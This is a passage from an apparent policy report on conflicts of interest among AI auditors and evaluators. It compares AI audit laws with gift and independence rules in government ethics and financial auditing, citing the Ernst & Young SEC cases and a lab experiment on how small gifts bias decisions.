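| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | No conflict of interest; 12-month gaps for related services; ten-year limit; no contingent fee | No specific rule | European Commission; the platform must also check before hiring | Up to 6% of turnover, on the platform |
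| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Independent of provider, competitors and interested operators; no conflicting consultancy | No specific rule | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, on the notified body; loss of approval |
| EU general-purpose AI code | "Independent external" evaluators with suitable expertise and security | No specific rule | EU AI Office | None for the code itself; fines on developers under the AI Act |
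| Illinois Act | No financial interest either way; no contingent pay | No specific rule in the audit clause | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, on the developer |
| California auditor laws | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence; 12-month look-back | Covered if likely to impair independence | Government Operations Agency | Unregistered auditors may not sell covered audits |
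| White House accord | The word "independent" | No specific rule | Each company's board committee | None |

### The record in New York City

For *Auditing Work* (2024), researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and their co-authors interviewed 16 people who worked with Local Law 144, including auditors. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and most companies thought the city's narrow definition of a hiring tool exempted them. The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers found that one legal definition covered four auditor roles, each offering different services.

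The sixteen interviews show that a definition can look clear and still leave auditors and their clients to decide what it means. They can't establish how often auditors lack independence, and the researchers were not studying meals or gifts.

Few employers appear to have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants that a tool was in use. An employer can decide that its software falls outside the definition, and outsiders can't easily check that decision, so the missing reports do not prove that hundreds of employers broke the law.

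The city has done little checking of its own. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. If the department overlooks missing audits, which it can spot from a company's website, it is unlikely to notice that an auditor accepted hospitality from the company.

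The other laws offer even less evidence about auditor independence. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Illinois won't require developers to have an audit until 2028. No regulator appears to have publicly punished anyone under these laws over an AI auditor's lack of independence.

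### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are due to hire outside auditors within weeks under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their leaders and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the promise does not define independence. The auditor must assess whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended, then report to a committee of the company's board.

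Under the US AI accord, the companies choose their own auditors. The accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it also creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

The White House announced deadlines on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. None of these deadlines is for a rule on what auditors may own or accept, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has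 agreed what would disqualify one.

The first appointments show why a definition would help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and tied them to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consultancy than to an audit. It will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

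Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing other significant commercial ties of this kind. Nothing in the accord's wording would forbid Anthropic from also naming Accenture as its auditor under the accord. California would bar Accenture from a covered audit if it had a business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. In Illinois, whether Accenture could do the audit would depend on the meaning of "financial interest".

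NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as working without uniform rules and in an unequal relationship with the companies they assess. The accord increases demand for their work but does not set uniform rules or make the relationship more equal.

### Gift limits for government evaluators

Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work for the Department of Commerce, so federal ethics rules for executive-branch employees apply to them. Those rules generally forbid gifts from companies that do business with the employee's agency or that the agency's work could substantially affect. An AI developer whose models the center tests would normally be such a company.

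The main exception, in section 2635.204 of the federal ethics regulations, allows unsolicited gifts worth up to $20 per occasion and $50 per calendar year from any one source. It never covers cash or shares. An employee can't accept a $60 dinner by paying the $40 above the limit, and must either decline it or pay the full market value. Coffee and doughnuts don't count as a gift unless they are part of a meal.

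If the evaluators in the hypothetical three-day visit were federal employees, each could accept an $18 lunch from the developer on each of the first two days. A third lunch would bring the total to $54, over the $50 annual limit, so they would have to pay for it themselves. They could accept only $14 more in gifts from that developer for the rest of the year, and they could not accept the restaurant dinner or the hotel room. The annual limit prevents evaluators on a long visit from accepting free lunches for weeks.

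Federal agencies may sometimes let an outside organisation pay for an employee to attend a meeting such as a conference. But the travel regulations don't allow this for events that an agency needs to carry out its statutory or regulatory functions, such as audits, inspections and site visits. An agency that sends staff to inspect a developer should therefore expect to pay for their hotel itself.

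Federal law is also more exact about shares than the evaluators' own policies. A federal employee generally can't work on a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or minor child. Exemptions cover diversified funds and holdings of up to $15,000 in publicly traded companies that are parties to the matter. Breaking this rule can be a crime, as can accepting a gift given because of an official act. Lesser breaches of the gift rules can lead to discipline by the agency. But these ethics regulations bind employees, so they may not cover an outside expert working under contract.

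The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its civil servants must follow the Civil Service Code. The code forbids them to accept gifts, hospitality or other benefits that might reasonably be seen to compromise their judgement or integrity. The UK has no national equivalent of the $20 limit. Departments set their own procedures for reporting and approving offers, and publish the hospitality their most senior officials receive.

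The British test is about appearance, so it can take account of who is paying and when. A sandwich from a developer might be acceptable at a large conference but unwise on the day before a report is due. The official has to make that judgement, perhaps on the spot. The American limit is cruder but easier to apply, and a private evaluator could write the same rule in one paragraph.

These rules require government evaluators to work without accepting hospitality, which is some evidence that other AI evaluators could too, although a small nonprofit may lack the travel budget that a government body has. The rules don't show that gifts would have biased the government evaluators.

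### Disclosure, standard contracts and cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for private auditors that these laws adopt only in part. They want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so that an insurer could look up the lead auditor before relying on a report. Disclosing an auditor's shares would not remove the incentive those shares create, so Brundage and colleagues also propose barring lead auditors from holding equity. This would be hard on former employees of private developers, who may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

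A register limited to jobs and investments would also miss hospitality. Adding a line for meals, travel and lodging would take almost no effort, but someone would have to decide whether to list minor items such as coffee. The federal exclusion for refreshments that are not part of a meal would settle most of those cases.

Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from choosing the auditor that demands the least access or accepts the most restrictions on publication. At present, the public sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Brundage and colleagues accept that details of an audit's scope should often stay confidential, and warn that standardised methods could lock in immature practices. Neither problem would prevent a standard clause on expenses, because who pays for an auditor's hotel is not a trade secret and has nothing to do with testing methods.

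They also want cooling-off periods in both directions between auditors and developers. California's 12-month rule covers people who move from a developer to an auditor, if they were responsible for the matter under audit. According to the official summary, California forbids auditors from discussing jobs with the developer only while they are taking part in the audit, so an evaluator could apply to the developer within days of finishing a favourable report.

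Requiring a long gap between working for a developer and auditing it creates a shortage of experts. Letting recent employees work on audits only as subcontractors would ease that shortage. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor could then lead in name only, while a subcontractor does the real work. As a partial solution, they propose making lead auditors sign their findings, which Illinois will require.

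### Paying auditors from a common fund

Even when contingent fees are banned, auditors have an incentive to please a client who can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into arrangements in which the developer does not pay its auditor directly. Their examples include payment by insurers, by business customers in regulated sectors, from a pool run by a regulator, or through an industry-wide levy. They do not recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence about how well they work.

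In a pooled fund, each developer would pay a set amount and an independent administrator would choose and pay the auditors. If the accord's six signatories each contributed $1 million, the fund could pay for 10 to 20 basic audits at the earlier estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 each, before administrative costs. A developer that disliked a report could not move its money to another auditor. The fund could also pay for auditors' flights, hotels and lunches, which would remove their most practical excuse for accepting them from the developer.

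The pool would shift the problem of influence to whoever runs it. If the developers controlled its board, they could favour lenient auditors collectively instead of individually. A regulator could run it, but a government that wanted its national AI companies to succeed might then put pressure on the regulator. Developers would also argue over how to divide the cost, since an equal levy would weigh most heavily on the smallest. An auditor paid entirely from the pool would still need the company's permission to access its model, and might soften a finding to keep that access.

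Brundage and colleagues favour studying payment by insurers because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate audit. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer has little financial reason to investigate whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Having business customers pay for audits may not be much better, because a company that has already built its products on a model could also prefer a reassuring report.

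Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to companies paying their auditors directly. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, but it pays Accenture directly.

### Auditing the auditors

The last safeguard is the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, modeled on the board that oversees accountants of listed American companies. It would examine audits, fine auditors, withdraw accreditation and write standards that need government approval. It could examine an audit by having another team repeat it with the same access. To keep the body independent, they suggest drawing its funds from varied sources, filling a substantial share of board seats from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and having several governments help appoint board members.

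A body with the power to inspect expense records could find hospitality that readers of an audit report would not see, but it would first need a rule to check those records against. Brundage and colleagues concede that passing the necessary laws could take years, that rigid standards could reduce auditing to box-ticking, and that loose standards would let developers look for a lenient auditor.

California will let organisations apply for a voluntary government credential as "independent verification organizations", in addition to its compulsory register. Before the bill became law, the trade group BSA objected that it set few objective minimum qualifications for applicants. The state agency was to consider whether an applicant could identify and manage conflicts of interest, but it had to develop the criteria itself. The objection is fair, although leaving the criteria to the agency also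 lets it write a gift rule without new legislation.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by licensing organisations to verify the largest developers' safety plans. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that the bill also addresses assessors' conflicts of interest and would have a federal watchdog review the market's independence every year. The bill would replace state safety laws, including Illinois's. It was still in committee in mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that one sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

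The newsletter's main concern is that too few organisations would qualify, so developers would wait months for an assessment. Scarcity would also make the independence rules harder to enforce. If only three firms held licences and one had accepted lavish hospitality from a developer, the regulator might well settle for a warning, because revoking that firm's licence would leave two firms to do all the work.

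## How financial auditing restricts gifts and punishes breaches

Financial auditors have explicit rules on gifts, which AI evaluators' published policies lack. The most important rules for large accounting firms come from IESBA, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All three would object if an auditor accepted a luxury holiday from the audited company, but they differ on whether an auditor may accept a dinner.

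### The international code

Under the IESBA code, an audit firm and its audit team may not accept gifts or hospitality from the audited company unless the value is "trivial and inconsequential". Section 420 applies this rule to audits of financial statements. Section 906 applies it to other assurance work, in which an accountant gives a formal conclusion on something else, such as whether a company complies with a law or has effective internal controls. An accounting firm that issued such a conclusion about an AI developer's safety controls would have to follow section 906, but METR would not, because it is not an accounting firm.

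Even a trivial gift breaks the code if the giver intends it to make someone act unethically. IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Pertaining to the Offering and Accepting of Inducements* (2018), a staff paper on how the board settled the wording, gives the example of a client who offers an auditor a cup of coffee at the client's office. The client may well hope to influence the auditor, but only by creating a pleasant working relationship.

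In auditing, the limit on a gift's value applies even if the giver means well. Some people who commented on the draft objected that accountants can rarely know what a giver intends, and that a gift which impairs objectivity does harm whatever the intent. The objection is sound, but the limit on value makes it matter less in auditing. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, guidance from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes a distillery whose finance chief offers its accountants tickets to a customer event and a bottle of limited-release whisky. Accountants who only advise on the distillery's tax might accept both, depending on the timing, value and intent, or go to the event and decline the bottle. Accountants doing assurance work would have to refuse the whole offer unless its value was trivial.

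IESBA puts no figure on "trivial and inconsequential". Several commenters found the phrase hard to apply and asked for a definition or a list of factors. The board replied that people generally understand both words in their dictionary sense. ICAEW's *Gifts and hospitality*, guidance from the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, also sets no standard threshold. Firms choose their own limits, which can vary with the type of client and its industry, so two firms that follow the same code can treat a $40 lunch differently.

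The profession forbids an auditor to accept a $200 dinner from a client, even though that client pays the auditor's firm $1 million for the audit. IESBA accepts that the fee creates a self-interest threat and might also create an intimidation threat. But the fee is necessary, because somebody has to pay for the audit, and the dinner is not.

The IESBA code also settles two questions that AI evaluators' policies and the Illinois Act leave open. An auditor may not directly own shares in the audited company, and neither may an immediate family member, such as a husband. They may hold shares through a fund whose investments they can't control, unless the holding is material to them, so an ordinary index fund would usually be acceptable. The code also bars audit firms from a close business relationship with the audited company, such as reselling its products, unless the relationship is insignificant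 to both sides and any financial interest is immaterial. A joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic would be hard to fit within that exception.

### The American institute's code

The AICPA has separate tests for gifts and entertainment. If the firm, a member of the audit team or anyone in a position to influence the audit accepts a gift from the client, the firm loses its independence unless the value is "clearly insignificant to the recipient". Entertainment only has to be "reasonable in the circumstances". The accountant judges this from facts such as the cost, the occasion, who took part, and whether business took place directly before, during or after.

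The frequency of other gifts and entertainment also matters. IESBA's gift sections contain no instruction to add small items together, but an auditor who accepted 15 free lunches would find it hard to justify calling the total trivial.

The AICPA's wording measures a gift by its significance "to the recipient", so a more powerful person could accept a larger gift. A $300 watch may be insignificant to a wealthy partner but not to a trainee on the same audit. A firm with billions of dollars in revenue could call almost any individual gift to the firm insignificant. An AI evaluator that borrowed this wording would do better to add a fixed limit that applies to everyone.

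The AICPA's rules also cover senior individuals at the client, so a finance chief can't avoid the rules by paying for a gift personally. The rules restrict what auditors give to clients as well as what they receive, because generosity in either direction can make the two sides too familiar.

### A sandwich, a dinner, a car and a hotel

Suppose the two evaluators in the hypothetical three-day visit work for an accounting firm and have come to report on the developer's safety controls. The developer offers each of them a $15 sandwich at a working meeting, a $200 restaurant dinner, a $60 car ride from the airport and three hotel nights at $250 a night.

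Both codes allow the sandwich unless there is an improper motive, which is unlikely. It is trivial under IESBA's test, and it would pass the AICPA's test whether the auditor classed it as a gift or as entertainment.

An auditor following IESBA's code should decline the $200 dinner or pay for it, because $200 is hard to call trivial. Under the AICPA's code, the auditor could argue that the dinner was reasonable because it followed a day's work and both teams discussed the audit there. Someone else could disagree because of the price, and the code would not settle the argument.

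The car ride is a borderline case under both sets of rules. Firms would disagree about whether $60 is trivial. It is also unclear whether the AICPA would class a ride to an office as a gift or as entertainment, because it doesn't closely resemble either. If the developer were already sending a half-empty shuttle to the airport, few people would object to the auditors taking two seats.

The hotel costs $750 per person, which is more than trivial. If it were treated as a gift, an auditor would have to refuse it under IESBA's code, and probably under the AICPA's too. But accounting firms routinely charge clients for travel, and a hotel that the firm chooses and bills under the contract is part of the audit's price. A resort suite would still be a problem, regardless of who booked it.

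| Offer | IESBA, sections 420 and 906 | AICPA, section 1.285 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 sandwich at a meeting | Acceptable unless the motive is improper | Acceptable |
| $200 dinner | Not acceptable | Uncertain; depends on the circumstances |
| $60 airport car | Uncertain; depends on the firm's limit | Uncertain; unclear which test applies |
| Three hotel nights, $750 | Not acceptable as a gift; probably acceptable as an agreed expense | Probably not acceptable as a gift; probably acceptable as an agreed expense |

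The international code would allow an auditor to pay the developer for lunch. IESBA considers that purchases from a client do not usually threaten independence if they are made at arm's length and in the normal course of business.

### The SEC's general standard

Auditors of companies that file accounts with the SEC must also meet its independence rules. The rules list relationships that disqualify an auditor as independent, such as certain investments and jobs. The list does not include dinners or friendships, but it is not exhaustive.

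A general standard, quoted in full in the SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP and Gregory S. Bednar* (2016), covers the rest. An auditor is not independent if it cannot exercise "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue within the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it cannot. New York City's rules on hiring tools use almost the same words. The SEC considers every relationship between the auditor and the client, so it can act against hospitality or friendship without a specific ban on either. However, the standard has no numerical limit that an auditor could use to decide whether a particular dinner is acceptable.

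An auditor who lacks independence cannot defend itself by showing that the accounts were accurate. The SEC cites a 1984 Supreme Court opinion that the public must also perceive financial statements as accurate. The SEC can also attribute one partner's lack of independence to the whole firm, which makes the firm's statement that it followed auditing standards false. The audited company can then be in breach too, because it must file accounts audited by an independent accountant.

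### Rotation and cooling-off

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, limits how long a partner can work on a client's audit. The partner who leads the audit of a listed company and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years. Under the SEC's rules, they can't return for another five. Other partners with a significant role may serve for seven years and must then spend two away. The accounting firm itself may keep the client indefinitely, unlike an auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act.

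An accounting firm with fewer than five listed audit clients and fewer than ten partners may keep the same partners on those clients' audits instead of rotating them, as long as the national oversight board reviews each audit at least every three years. Many AI evaluators would be small enough to want a similar exemption, but they have no oversight board to carry out the reviews.

The Act also has a one-year cooling-off period. If someone who worked on a company's audit within a year becomes its chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer or equivalent, the accounting firm can no longer act as its independent auditor. Both sides therefore have a reason to wait, since the company would have to find another auditor and the firm would lose a client. Under such a rule, an AI developer that hired its evaluator's lead tester might find only two or three other organisations able to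 replace the evaluator.

### The partner and the finance chief

Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms, had audited a New York company since 1996. In 2010 the company, including its finance chief, said it was dissatisfied and might change auditors. Ernst & Young offered a new team under a partner named Gregory Bednar, and the company kept the firm. A senior colleague told Bednar that the company was a "troubled account", and he understood that his job included repairing the relationship. Other partners ran the audit day to day.

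Bednar became a close friend of the finance chief. According to the SEC, they took at least seven social trips out of town together with no valid business purpose. They went to a football playoff game in Green Bay and the Masters golf tournament in Augusta, and Bednar and his wife spent three nights over Easter at the finance chief's holiday home. The two men exchanged hundreds of personal messages. Several times, Bednar flew to the New York area for a sporting event with his friend and left without doing any audit work.

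Bednar ran up about $109,000 in entertainment expenses over three audits: $29,545 in 2012, $52,119 in 2013 and $27,333 in 2014. He claimed most of this from Ernst & Young, except for tickets supplied by the firm's ticket buyer, and the firm billed most of his claims to the client as audit expenses. The client's shareholders therefore paid for much of the entertainment of the executive whose accounts Bednar was supposed to check for them.

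Bednar mostly gave gifts and hospitality rather than accepting them, but IESBA's sections 420 and 906 restrict only what auditors accept. When commenters asked IESBA to extend the sections to what auditors offer and to gifts involving their families, it decided that this was beyond the project's scope and should wait for a later review. IESBA's general rules on inducements do apply to offers, but breaking them "might" threaten independence and does not automatically end it. The AICPA's test is clearer because an auditor loses independence by offering entertainment that is unreasonable in the circumstances. Both codes would have caught Bednar's Easter visit, but that was a small part of the problem.

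Giving gifts could compromise the auditor because Ernst & Young had assigned him to keep the client happy, and he had also formed a friendship there. Asking a difficult question about the accounts could have upset the client and damaged the friendship. An AI evaluator who regularly bought concert tickets for a developer's head of safety would be in a similar position, even if the developer never bought anything in return.

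The SEC did not find that Bednar avoided any such question, or that the company's accounts were wrong. Neither finding was necessary, because the offence was claiming to be independent when a reasonable investor would have thought otherwise. The case is good evidence of how hospitality and friendship can grow together in an audit, but a single case can't show whether gift rules make audits more accurate. That requires comparing many audits, as researchers who study auditors' social ties have tried to do.

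### What Ernst & Young knew

Ernst & Young already had rules against much of this. Its policies required a valid business purpose for activities with clients, barred partners from taking holidays with a client's employees, and prohibited giving or accepting gifts and hospitality beyond normal courtesies. Bednar had training on these policies and certified in each of the three years that he had complied with them.

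The firm's managers noticed Bednar's spending in October 2012, when a spreadsheet for a single quarter showed that he had claimed $80,359 in expenses across all his clients, including $31,852 for entertainment. This was twice as much as the next highest spender in his practice. His manager spoke to him about reducing it, and Bednar replied that he was catching up on old claims. His manager and another senior partner who knew about the spending treated it as a budget problem, and neither asked whether he had become too close to a client.

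Another partner on the audit knew of at least four overnight trips and went on one of them. In September 2014 an employee of the client asked for a breakdown of the expenses on its bill. The audit team reviewed an internal spreadsheet that listed more than $18,000 of Bednar's costs as "entertainment", then sent the client a version that labelled them "meals". The employee wrote back to ask how Bednar's expenses had reached $32,000 when he had rarely been at headquarters, but nobody answered.

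In February 2015 Bednar asked two senior partners whether the firm would help pay for tickets to another Masters trip, which was partly a retirement party for the finance chief. One partner declined to pay but thanked him for his "continued focus on building long lasting client relationships". The next month a regulator asked about the friendship, and the finance chief did not go on the trip.

The firm's managers had reason to value what Bednar was doing, because an unhappy client might have left. IESBA forbids firms to reward senior audit partners for selling other services to the companies they audit, but that rule would not have covered Bednar's assignment to keep the company as an audit client. AI evaluators also have reason to keep developers happy. If a nonprofit asks one employee both to lead an assessment and to maintain good relations with the developer, those two jobs will sometimes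 conflict.

Ernst & Young agreed to pay $4.975 million, without admitting or denying the findings. About $3.6 million of this was disgorgement (giving up money earned through the breach) and $1.2 million was a penalty. The settlement covered both the friendship and a separate SEC finding that the firm had failed to get proper approval for some unrelated services. Bednar paid $45,000, less than half of what he had spent on entertainment, and lost the right to practise before the SEC, though he could apply for reinstatement after three years. By the time of the settlement, Ernst & Young had asked him to leave and the client had dismissed the firm.

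### The auditor and the accounting chief

The SEC brought its second case on the same day. From March 2012 to June 2014, Pamela Hartford, an Ernst & Young partner, had a romantic relationship with Robert Brehl, the chief accounting officer of another client, while she worked on its audit. The SEC's *Ernst & Young, Former Partners Charged With Violating Auditor Independence Rules* (2016) describes the two cases as the agency's first enforcement actions over close personal relationships between auditors and clients' staff.

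Hartford's supervisor, Michael Kamienski, learned of facts that suggested a relationship but did not make reasonable inquiries or tell the firm's independence group. Ernst & Young paid $4.366 million, and Hartford and Brehl paid $25,000 each. The SEC suspended all three from practising before it. Brehl could apply to return after one year, and Hartford and Kamienski after three.

The alleged breach was the relationship, so even a perfectly enforced gift rule would not have helped. Some evaluators who spend months in a developer's office will make close friends there, even if most don't start romantic relationships. Their colleagues are usually best placed to notice. In both Ernst & Young cases, colleagues noticed something but kept it to themselves or treated it as somebody else's business.

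Ernst & Young blamed the individuals, saying in a statement quoted in City AM's *EY pays $9.3m to settle charges that former auditors got 'too close'* that their decisions had "betrayed the trust placed in them". That is partly fair, but the SEC's findings about the spreadsheets and the unanswered questions make it hard to see Bednar as a lone rule-breaker whom nobody could have stopped.

### How firms check their own staff

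Accounting firms commonly require staff to get approval before accepting anything above a set value, and to record offers in a gift register. The ICAEW advises accountants who are unsure to consult their firm's ethics partner, a senior colleague responsible for such questions. Approval works best when the person giving it does not depend on the client; Bednar's managers would have been poor judges because they wanted to keep the account.

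A register is cheap and can reveal a pattern that no single entry would, but it depends on people reporting themselves. Bednar entered his spending in Ernst & Young's expense system, sometimes with incorrect details, and the totals were still alarming. The firm had no system to alert it when a partner's entertainment spending became abnormal or when someone charged entertainment to a client, by mistake or on purpose.

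Annual declarations have a similar weakness. Ernst & Young required all its audit professionals to certify each year that they followed its independence policies, and managers and more senior staff to do so every quarter. In its checks, the firm asked about family, employment and financial relationships with the client, but not specifically about close friendships. Bednar could therefore sign a general statement of compliance without being asked directly about his friendship with the finance chief.

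After the violations, Ernst & Young began requiring its audit teams to ask their own members and the client's managers about close relationships, frequent entertainment and shared holidays. Asking both sides is sensible because two people would then have to lie to hide something. The firm also built a system to monitor the frequency and amount of entertainment spending. An evaluator with 30 employees could do much the same with a form and a spreadsheet.

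Training is harder to rely on. The SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) reports that the firm admitted its audit professionals had cheated on exams they needed for their accounting licences, including ethics exams, and that it had withheld evidence from investigators. The penalty was the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm. Passing an ethics test evidently doesn't prove that someone has learned the rules, and Bednar broke them even though he knew them.

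Firms also need controls before an audit begins. In a separate case, the SEC charged Ernst & Young and three of its current or former partners with improperly interfering in a company's choice of auditor while the firm was competing for the work (SEC, 2021). The firm, the partners and an executive at the company together paid more than $10 million. The AICPA's independence clause on gifts applies only during the engagement, so it would not cover a dinner at the bidding stage, although the institute's general rules on integrity might. AI developers are choosing their auditors this month under the White House accord, so now is a good time for evaluators to start declining such dinners.

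### When a firm finds a breach

An accounting firm that discovers it has broken section 906 must first end the relationship that caused the breach. It must then decide whether it can still issue a report, considering whether a reasonable and informed outsider would think its objectivity was compromised. If it can't remedy the breach, it must tell its client and take steps to end the work. If it thinks it can, it must discuss the remedy with the client, and take steps to end the work if the client doesn't agree that the remedy is adequate. The firm must document all of this.

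The breach provisions require the firm to inform whoever hired it, or the people who oversee the audited organisation. In an AI audit, this would leave out others who rely on the report. An insurer, for example, might never learn that one of the auditors had accepted a weekend of hospitality from the developer. An AI evaluator could follow IESBA's steps and also disclose any remaining conflicts in the report itself, as METR does.

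### Inspections by the oversight board

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI. The Act provides for yearly inspections of firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections of other firms at least every three years. Inspectors read the working papers from a sample of a firm's audits and question the people who did the work. They also examine the firm's quality controls, including how it monitors independence. The board can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing listed companies.

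An inspector who reads only the working papers might miss a friendship. The evidence against Bednar was in expense claims, emails and text messages. The PCAOB assisted the SEC's investigation, but the settlement order omits how the regulator that inquired in March 2015 had learned of the relationship.

The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to cooperate, but the published inspection report may omit a serious weakness in how a firm monitored hospitality while it was signing audits.

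Enforcement cases don't show how often auditors break the gift rules, because undiscovered breaches leave no public record. The SEC's two cases might include most of the serious friendships between auditors and clients in 2016 or a tiny fraction of them. An increase in cases could mean auditors were behaving worse or that regulators were looking harder. Bednar's friendship lasted through three audits despite a written policy, annual declarations, an expense system and several colleagues who knew about the trips. This suggests that a firm can miss even a conspicuous breach, and a free lunch or a modest hotel room would be much easier to miss.

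## Laboratory experiments on gifts, bias and disclosure

In the Ernst & Young case, Gregory Bednar's friendship with a client coincided with about $109,000 of entertainment and an assignment to keep the account. Even if his audits had been lenient, nobody could have said which of the three was responsible. Researchers can separate such influences in the laboratory by giving only some participants a gift, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their decisions. The drawback is that the participants are usually students making quick decisions for small sums.

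### Influence without a bargain

A developer's gift can influence an evaluator even when the two have not made a corrupt bargain, such as a holiday in return for a lenient report. One reason is reciprocity. An evaluator who has accepted dinner may feel that harsh wording would be ungrateful. They may also like their hosts more after a pleasant evening, and so care more about how the report will affect those hosts.

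These feelings can more easily sway an evaluator's judgment when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a developer's monitoring system misses four of 100 simulated attacks. An evaluator who likes the team could sincerely call this a good result for a new system, while one who doesn't could just as sincerely call it a serious gap. People tend to find the conclusion they want more convincing, which psychologists call self-serving interpretation.

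The threat of a fine or prison sentence might deter someone who knowingly sells a finding, but it does little to deter someone who thinks their judgement is sound, because they see nothing they need to stop doing. If gifts influence evaluators without a bargain, a rule must either keep the gift away from the evaluator or have someone who didn't receive it check the judgement.

### Choosing for a stranger

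In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) tried to rule out every reason to reciprocate a gift other than the gift itself. Their experiment involved 740 undergraduates in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017). An earlier working paper (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012), which covers 356 students, describes the procedure in detail.

Each round had four players: two producers, a client, and a decision maker who chose one producer's product for the client. A product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. The decision maker was told to act in the client's best interest and earned 20 tokens whichever product they chose, but a bad choice left the client worse off. The chosen producer earned 16 tokens and the other earned nothing.

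One producer received an extra token and could keep it or pass it to the decision maker, who then got two tokens and couldn't refuse them. This happened before anyone saw the products, so the gift carried no information about their quality. Players changed partners anonymously after each of the 20 rounds, and producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked, so returning the favour could not earn another gift. Judging by the students' average earnings, two tokens were worth less than ten euro cents.

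The table gives the working paper's figures for how often decision makers chose the product of the producer who could give a gift.

| That producer's product, by average payoff | Gifts impossible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |
| 2 tokens better than its rival | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| Equal to its rival | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| 2 tokens worse | Under 10% | 47% | Almost never |
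| 6 tokens worse | Under 10% | 49% | Almost never |

The most striking result is in the bottom row, where almost half the decision makers chose the giver's product after a gift, even though nobody could honestly think it was better for the client. In one of those rounds, the giver's product paid the client either 5 or 15 tokens, while the rival's paid either 13 or 19.

The effect shrank somewhat as the sample grew, but it was still large for a gift worth a few cents. In the online appendix to the published article, Malmendier and Schmidt estimate that a gift raised the giver's chances by 29 percentage points, compared with 34 in the working paper. For the much worse products, the increase was 27 points.

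Withholding a gift also affected decisions. When a producer with the better product kept the token, decision makers chose that product only 56% of the time, compared with 92% when gifts were impossible. If evaluators come to expect dinner, a developer that doesn't offer one could get a worse evaluation. A general ban would help because nobody would expect dinner.

### Knowing about the influence and yielding to it

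Almost all the decision makers agreed that the producer wanted to influence them, and 62.5% admitted that the gifts had strongly affected their decisions. On average they estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64.0% of the time, close to the true figure of 63.9%. They thought other decision makers had done worse.

This weakens the case for training as a remedy, since an evaluator who has learned that gifts influence people might still return the favour. It also means that gift bias isn't always unconscious.

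Malmendier and Schmidt explain the result with a simple model, in which a gift creates a bond that makes the recipient care more about the giver. Suppose the decision maker gives every other player's payoff the same weight, *α*, and a gift multiplies the giver's weight by *k*. Choosing the giver's product gives that producer 16 tokens, takes 16 from the rival, and costs the client some amount *Δ*. The decision maker favours the giver when

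16*kα* > 16*α* + *αΔ*, or *k* > 1 + *Δ*/16.

If the client loses 6 tokens, *k* only has to exceed 1.375. A decision maker who cares roughly 38% more about the giver than about everyone else would therefore choose a clearly worse product for the client.

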